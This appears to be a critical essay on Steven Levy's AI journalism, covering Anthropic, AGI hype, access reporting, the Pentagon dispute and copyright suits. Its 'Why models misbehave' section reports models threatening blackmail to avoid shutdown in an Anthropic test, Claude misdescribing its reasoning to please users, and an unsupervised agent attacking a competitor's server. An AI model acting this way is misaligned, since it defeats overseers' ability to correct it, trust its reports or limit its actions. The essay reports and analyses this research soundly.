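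Later that autumn Levy traced the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper on the military dangers of new technologies while he was a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Almost nobody noticed the phrase. In the early 2000s the researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same words to a colleague, Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book, and the term spread from there. Gubrud afterwards pointed out that he had used it first. Levy's article is a nice piece of reporting, because it is easy to forget that the term was first used as part of a warning now that companies treat AGI as a business goal.

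In May 2026 Levy wrote about AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The article's print title was "Agents of Chaos".

### Inside Anthropic

Levy had already written about Anthropic in May 2024, when its researchers reported progress in interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. They had found patterns of activity inside Claude, the company's model, that corresponded to particular concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the bridge pattern, Claude brought the bridge into answers where it did not belong. This showed that the pattern affected the model's output and did not just appear alongside mentions of the bridge. Anthropic published its method, so outside scientists could try it on models whose inner workings were open to them, but not on Claude itself.

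The headline of Levy's longer feature, from March 2025, begins "If Anthropic Succeeds" and describes the future the company hopes for, a nation of benevolent AI geniuses. The image comes from a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Levy told CJR that he sat in on some of Anthropic's meetings and interviewed Dario Amodei several times. He also quoted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, among others. He had not intended to make Claude a theme, but staff kept bringing it up in the meetings, and he noticed that they treated it rather like another employee. He has an "ironclad rule" that whatever he finds inside a place will be more interesting than what he expected.

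Levy could only have got a detail like the one about Claude by being there, and his interviewer remembered it. It is good evidence of how people at Anthropic talked, but much weaker evidence of how much work Claude was doing, which would require records of the work or a comparison with a team that didn't use Claude. Anthropic also sells Claude to businesses, and staff treating it as a colleague is excellent advertising. They need not have been performing for Levy, since people who build a product and use it all day may sincerely overrate it.

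Anthropic's account of its motives is even harder to check. The company says it builds powerful models partly so that its safety practices will push competitors to adopt similar ones, which it calls a race to the top. Levy can establish that Amodei says this, and after several long interviews he can form a view of whether Amodei means it. But he would have to report on the competitors to find out whether they behave differently because of Anthropic.

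He pressed harder on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Daniela Amodei told him that she was no expert on it, did not identify with the term and thought it "a bit outdated". Askell said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme of the organisation. But Levy pointed out that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's best-known philanthropies and had joined Anthropic that January. He also noted that Askell's former husband, William MacAskill, was one of the movement's originators.

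Readers who knew the movement were astonished, and several of them added to Levy's list. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign a pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give away part of his income. Three of the movement's largest funders had invested early in Anthropic. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a member of the trust that can, at least in theory, exercise significant control over the company. Readers learn more about the institution from these connections than from the marriages, and Levy's passage would have been stronger if he had relied on them instead.

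Not everyone thought the quotations were evasive. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought they were misleading when read in isolation, and had some sympathy for anyone facing a journalist armed with their old public statements. But the same employee said Anthropic was vastly closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company. Others thought it sensible for Anthropic to keep its distance, because the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a prominent supporter, had damaged the movement's reputation.

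### The objection to access reporting

In May 2025, CJR's interviewer raised with Levy the objection, held by some journalists, that any coverage of an AI company that is not openly critical, or does not expose wrongdoing, ends up promoting the company's narrative. Reporters who repeat executives' claims about AI may also help exaggerate what it will do.

Levy answered that if a company like Anthropic gives him access, he will give it a fair hearing and let it tell its story, not go in to trash it. He will also talk to outsiders and critics. He wants to record who the company's people are and how they work. Critics can then point to what the company told him, and readers on any side of the argument can use what they need.

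The effective altruism passage supports his argument well. Anthropic's critics did what he said critics would do and checked what the company's leaders had told him against the public record. Without the feature, they would not have had those statements to check. Alexander had done something similar with the OpenAI interview ten years before. But in both cases the critics already knew the subject well and were willing to do a lot of work, while most readers of a magazine feature will not look up who sits on a company's trust.

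Some readers of Levy's OpenAI feature come away with the company's view of itself. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, called the feature "wonderful" after inviting readers to imagine themselves at the vanguard of the world, about to unleash something that nobody else can picture. This response shows how easily an inside account can become a story about heroes. However, one enthusiastic reader does not prove that the feature was promotional, and a reporter who wants to explain people's beliefs has to make them intelligible.

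Levy's remarks about Microsoft are a little awkward for his own defence. He told CJR that the balance between the success story and the antitrust questions "gives the whole package credibility". He is right, but the company benefits from that credibility too. A flattering article with some hard questions helps Microsoft more than a purely flattering one, which few readers would believe. The questions can still be sincere, but critical passages alone do not show that a feature is independent of the company's narrative.

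The bigger weakness of Levy's reporting is that it can miss what his sources have no reason to mention or are not free to discuss. The *‘Anthropic’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists his 2024 interpretability article along with an exchange from the same year about lifetime non-disparagement agreements. Oliver Habryka, an outsider who runs the discussion site LessWrong, had written from private information that Anthropic asked some employees to promise not to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that some past agreements had been unclear. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns. A reporter sitting in on Anthropic's meetings would have been unlikely to hear of this, and former employees who believed the agreements bound them to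 silence would have had good reason not to tell him.

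## Columns and interviews: what Levy says about AI

In his features, Levy mostly lets the AI companies explain themselves. He gives his own opinions in columns, essays, and interviews with other journalists. He agrees with the companies that AI is hugely important, but he doubts that they put safety first, and he sounded much gloomier about this in spring 2026 than he had a year earlier.

### Hype and AGI

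In the May 2025 CJR interview where he also defended access reporting, Levy said he did not think AI was overhyped. He said he didn't need a publicist from Anthropic to tell him that large language models were a big deal, because anyone can use one and see it do things computers couldn't do a few years before. He added that AI was not all good and that its dangers were real.

Levy was more careful about dates. Other people were predicting AGI in two, five or ten years, but he declined to pick a number. He said that even twenty years would be "a flash", and that AGI would still be huge if it took forty. He acknowledged that people disagree about whether it will happen at all, but he thought the world in forty years would be stranger to people now than 2025 would be to people in 1985. That is a large claim, since the years from 1985 to 2025 brought the web, the smartphone and the chatbot.

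Models have become far more capable since Levy spoke, and using a chatbot is good evidence of what it can do. But much of the hype is about what will happen to companies, jobs and governments, and using a chatbot is weaker evidence of that. *The AI Skeptics*, a podcast episode from February 2026, divides the doubters into three camps. The writer Ed Zitron considers the AI boom a con by the technology industry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks language models cannot reach AGI without new ideas. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI is powerful but calls it a "normal technology" that people will adopt slowly because institutions change slowly.

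Narayanan has the best case against Levy, because it doesn't depend on the models being bad. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A person can be astonished by a chatbot, as Levy was, and still overestimate how soon it will change the way a hospital or a court works. Levy's forty years leave plenty of room for slow adoption, though, so he and Narayanan may disagree less than the word "overhyped" suggests.

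The journalist Max Read made a different complaint in his interview with CJR. Several well-known journalists had been calling AGI the most consequential story in the world. Read linked their mood to a cycle of hype and scepticism dating back to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and he wanted journalists to say precisely what they meant. Levy was not that precise with CJR, because he never said what a system would have to do to count as AGI. His later articles on the Microsoft contract and the origin of the term show that he knew how much people disagree about what it means.

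### Why models misbehave

Levy's main article on the dangers of AI is "Why AI Breaks Bad", from October 2025, about a safety test at Anthropic. As Salvaggio (2025) describes in *The Black Box Myth*, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the role of assistant in an invented firm, along with emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was apparently having an affair. Claude wrote messages threatening to blackmail him. Longreads (2025), a site that recommends long articles, reports in its summary of Levy's piece that Anthropic also ran the test on models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, and that they resorted to blackmail too.

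Levy wanted to know why, but Anthropic could not fully explain it, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had stressed in June. So he turned to interpretability researchers, who hope that making models transparent will help make them behave better. But Levy reported that the models were improving much faster than efforts to understand them, and Anthropic's team admitted that the spread of AI agents made the problem more urgent.

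Fortune (2025) reported in March that the team had given Claude a hard maths problem with a wrong hint, and found that it could misrepresent its reasoning to please the user. On an easier problem Claude described a calculation, but Josh Batson, one of the researchers, said their techniques revealed no evidence that Claude had performed it. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be false, so asking Claude why it threatened the engineer would not establish the reason.

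Salvaggio objected to the dramatic coverage of the blackmail test because he thought a model given such a prompt would inevitably produce the threats. This is a fair point, since a planned shutdown and a secret affair make it fairly obvious what happens next. Anthropic also wanted a striking result. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted on his blog a member of the company's alignment-science team, who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

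None of this makes the result false, and the behaviour of other companies' models suggests the problem was not peculiar to Claude. But a test designed to be vivid cannot show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use. The coverage also risked making other companies less open. Anthropic had published the blackmail result itself, in a 120-page safety report, and a writer for Fortune (2025) worried that a backlash would discourage others from doing the same.

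Phrases like "breaks bad" and "going rogue" describe software as if it were a person turning to crime. In August, *Going rogue* (Ahmed, 2026) asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models this way, since such metaphors may add to the problem they are supposed to explain. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* gives a more mechanical account. Software called a harness prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer, writes a new prompt describing what happened, and repeats the loop without human supervision. One of his examples is an OpenAI system that attacked a competitor's server after reportedly running for days without anyone checking on it.

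Newport puts more of the responsibility on the people who leave the loop running. The research Levy wrote about is still needed to explain why the model proposed the attack.

In a 2026 column Levy argued that understanding the models better calls for more caution, although understanding a machine usually helps people make it safer. Batson's findings suggest how Levy could be right, because they showed people who relied on Claude's written reasoning to check its work that this check was weaker than it looked. But interpretability can also lead to repairs. Anthropic's researchers had already changed what Claude wrote by strengthening its Golden Gate Bridge pattern. If they could remove dangerous behaviour as reliably, better understanding would be a reason for less caution.

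In another 2026 column, Levy argues that controlling AI models should take priority over settling whether they are conscious. People who study consciousness are far from agreeing about it. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, introduces a prize-winning essay by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness is inseparable from life and that complex computation alone will not produce it. But a blackmail email sent by an AI system does the same harm whether or not the system is conscious.

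Levy had described similar priorities in *Artificial Life*. Thomas Ray confined his evolving programs to a simulated computer before anyone had settled whether they were alive. Still, the questions of control and consciousness may be hard to separate. If a model could suffer, some ways of controlling it might be cruel, and people would need at least a rough answer about consciousness to know which ones.

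### Silicon Valley and Trump

Levy used to think that politicians mattered much less than technology. In November 2016, just after Donald Trump's first election, he wrote that Backchannel would go on covering technology instead of Trump. Boing Boing (2016) quotes him asking, "Who was king during the industrial revolution in England?" and arguing that in the long run people like Galileo and James Watt have more influence than the Napoleons. He conceded that Trump's policies would affect the industry. Boing Boing replied that his glaring omission was Facebook's role in helping to elect Trump, which made Trump part of the technology story.

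Nine years later, Levy had reached a similar view. His WIRED essay *I Thought I Knew Silicon Valley. I Was Wrong* (September 2025) describes the collapse of the idealism that had drawn him to technology. He interviewed, among others, Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had consulted for Amazon, Google and Meta. In January 2025 Lemley had dropped Meta as a client over what he called Mark Zuckerberg's "descent into toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness". Powerful people encouraged him in private, but by July very few had followed his example.

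Marcellus, an investment firm, published an extract under the same title that includes some of the explanations Levy heard. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who has worked for Airbnb and OpenAI, told him that technology leaders could avoid politics until their software reached taxis, short-term rentals and food delivery, where it ran into existing laws. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, was more alarmed, saying that a tiny number of billionaires who control the flow of information had allied themselves with the most fearsome political power in the world. Levy himself thinks technology once spoke truth to power "in its own geeky way".

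In *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, Weber (2026) remembers the period much as Levy does. Weber edited *The Industry Standard*, a San Francisco newsmagazine, during the dot-com boom, and recalls that people believed the internet would empower everyone.

Other observers think there was less idealism to lose. Kara Swisher, who has covered technology for three decades, says in The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* that she never thought tech leaders were liberal. If they considered politics at all, she says, they were "libertarian-light". Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, notes that WIRED put Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, on its cover in August 1995, when Levy was already writing for the magazine.

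Calling Silicon Valley "always libertarian" is too simple, however. American Affairs quotes the journalist Gregory Ferenstein, who calls its ideology pro-market but "not pro-liberty". The magazine also discusses a 2017 survey in which technology founders were liberal on social issues and taxes but opposed regulation. The New Republic reports that 98 percent of the industry's donations went to Democrats in 2020, while by late 2025 nearly three-quarters of its political spending went to Republicans. Elon Musk accounted for nearly half of that total. Without him, the spending would have been split about evenly, which is still a big change in five years.

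Levy is right that the industry changed sides, but it disliked regulation even before that. He could have found a hint of this in *Hackers*, since a libertarian can accept the principle "mistrust authority" as readily as an anti-war protester can.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Levy published "AI Safety Meets the War Machine" in his Backchannel newsletter in February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In early March he explained his views on two public radio programmes, WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* and WNYC's *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff*.

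Anthropic had signed a contract worth roughly $200 million in the summer of 2025, and Claude became the first AI model cleared for the military's classified networks. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human oversight. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that Anthropic drop these limits. Levy told WBUR that the trouble may have begun after the American raid in Venezuela, when the Pentagon apparently heard that Anthropic had misgivings about Claude's part in it. Anthropic denied this.

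Dario Amodei refused to give in, and at the end of February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government typically uses for foreign companies. A day later American forces attacked Iran, reportedly using Claude.

Levy thought the Pentagon could simply have found another supplier. Instead, he told WBUR, the government was trying to "end you as a company". President Trump seemed to want a ban on dealing with any firm that did business with Anthropic, which sells mainly to corporations. This was quite a change from 2016, when Levy considered the flaws of political leaders irrelevant to the history of technology.

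Levy shared Anthropic's concern about weapons. He told WNYC that people have to check AI's work carefully even in research, and more carefully still when the work is choosing whom to kill. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not remove the danger of surveillance, because the government can legally use public information and data from brokers, and AI could combine them into something far more intrusive.

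On the same WBUR programme, Heather Roff, the main author of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, found it unclear where Anthropic drew the line on "fully autonomous" weapons. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Some weapons already do this, such as missiles that find a radar signal and lock on to it, and Pentagon policy allows more of them after testing and approval. "Fully autonomous" could also mean a weapon that launches itself, but Roff did not know of any military that wanted one. Levy's armies of drones, killing without a human's consent, are somewhere between these two kinds, and it would be hard to write a rule against them that did not also cover existing missiles.

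Levy said on WNYC that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the rest were trying to make AI safe, but that he thought reaching AGI first was a higher priority for them. A couple of years earlier, companies and politicians had talked about regulation, and about international bodies that might keep AI out of certain kinds of warfare. "That's all gone now," he said, and he saw "a rather bleak outcome".

Levy included Anthropic even though he had reported its hope of starting a race to the top a year earlier. OpenAI had meanwhile rushed to take Anthropic's place at the Pentagon. The contract shows a weakness in Anthropic's theory, since a customer who dislikes one company's limits can go to a competitor, but one contract does not refute the theory.

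### Authors and training data

Levy has a more personal interest in how AI companies treat books. He sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its members' work to train AI models. He told CJR that he abstained from the council's vote to sue because he writes about both companies. Abstaining was sensible, but he still has a conflict of interest, since he helps run an organisation that is suing companies he covers and, as the author of eight books, could benefit if authors win. It helps that he discusses the conflict openly.

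Levy thinks "there has to be money passing hands" for the books AI companies train on. He said books are arguably the most valuable writing for that purpose, and that companies that talk of spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres should have some billions for the data. That comparison shows only that they could afford to pay. He also thought the companies were responsible for building systems whose output does not infringe copyright.

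Levy called the lawsuit "a jump ball", meaning that either side could win. The Guild had lost an earlier case against Google when a judge ruled that Google Books was fair use, the part of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Levy thought Congress should write an explicit rule that was fair to everyone, but that this was too much to ask. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation", an Authors Alliance article.
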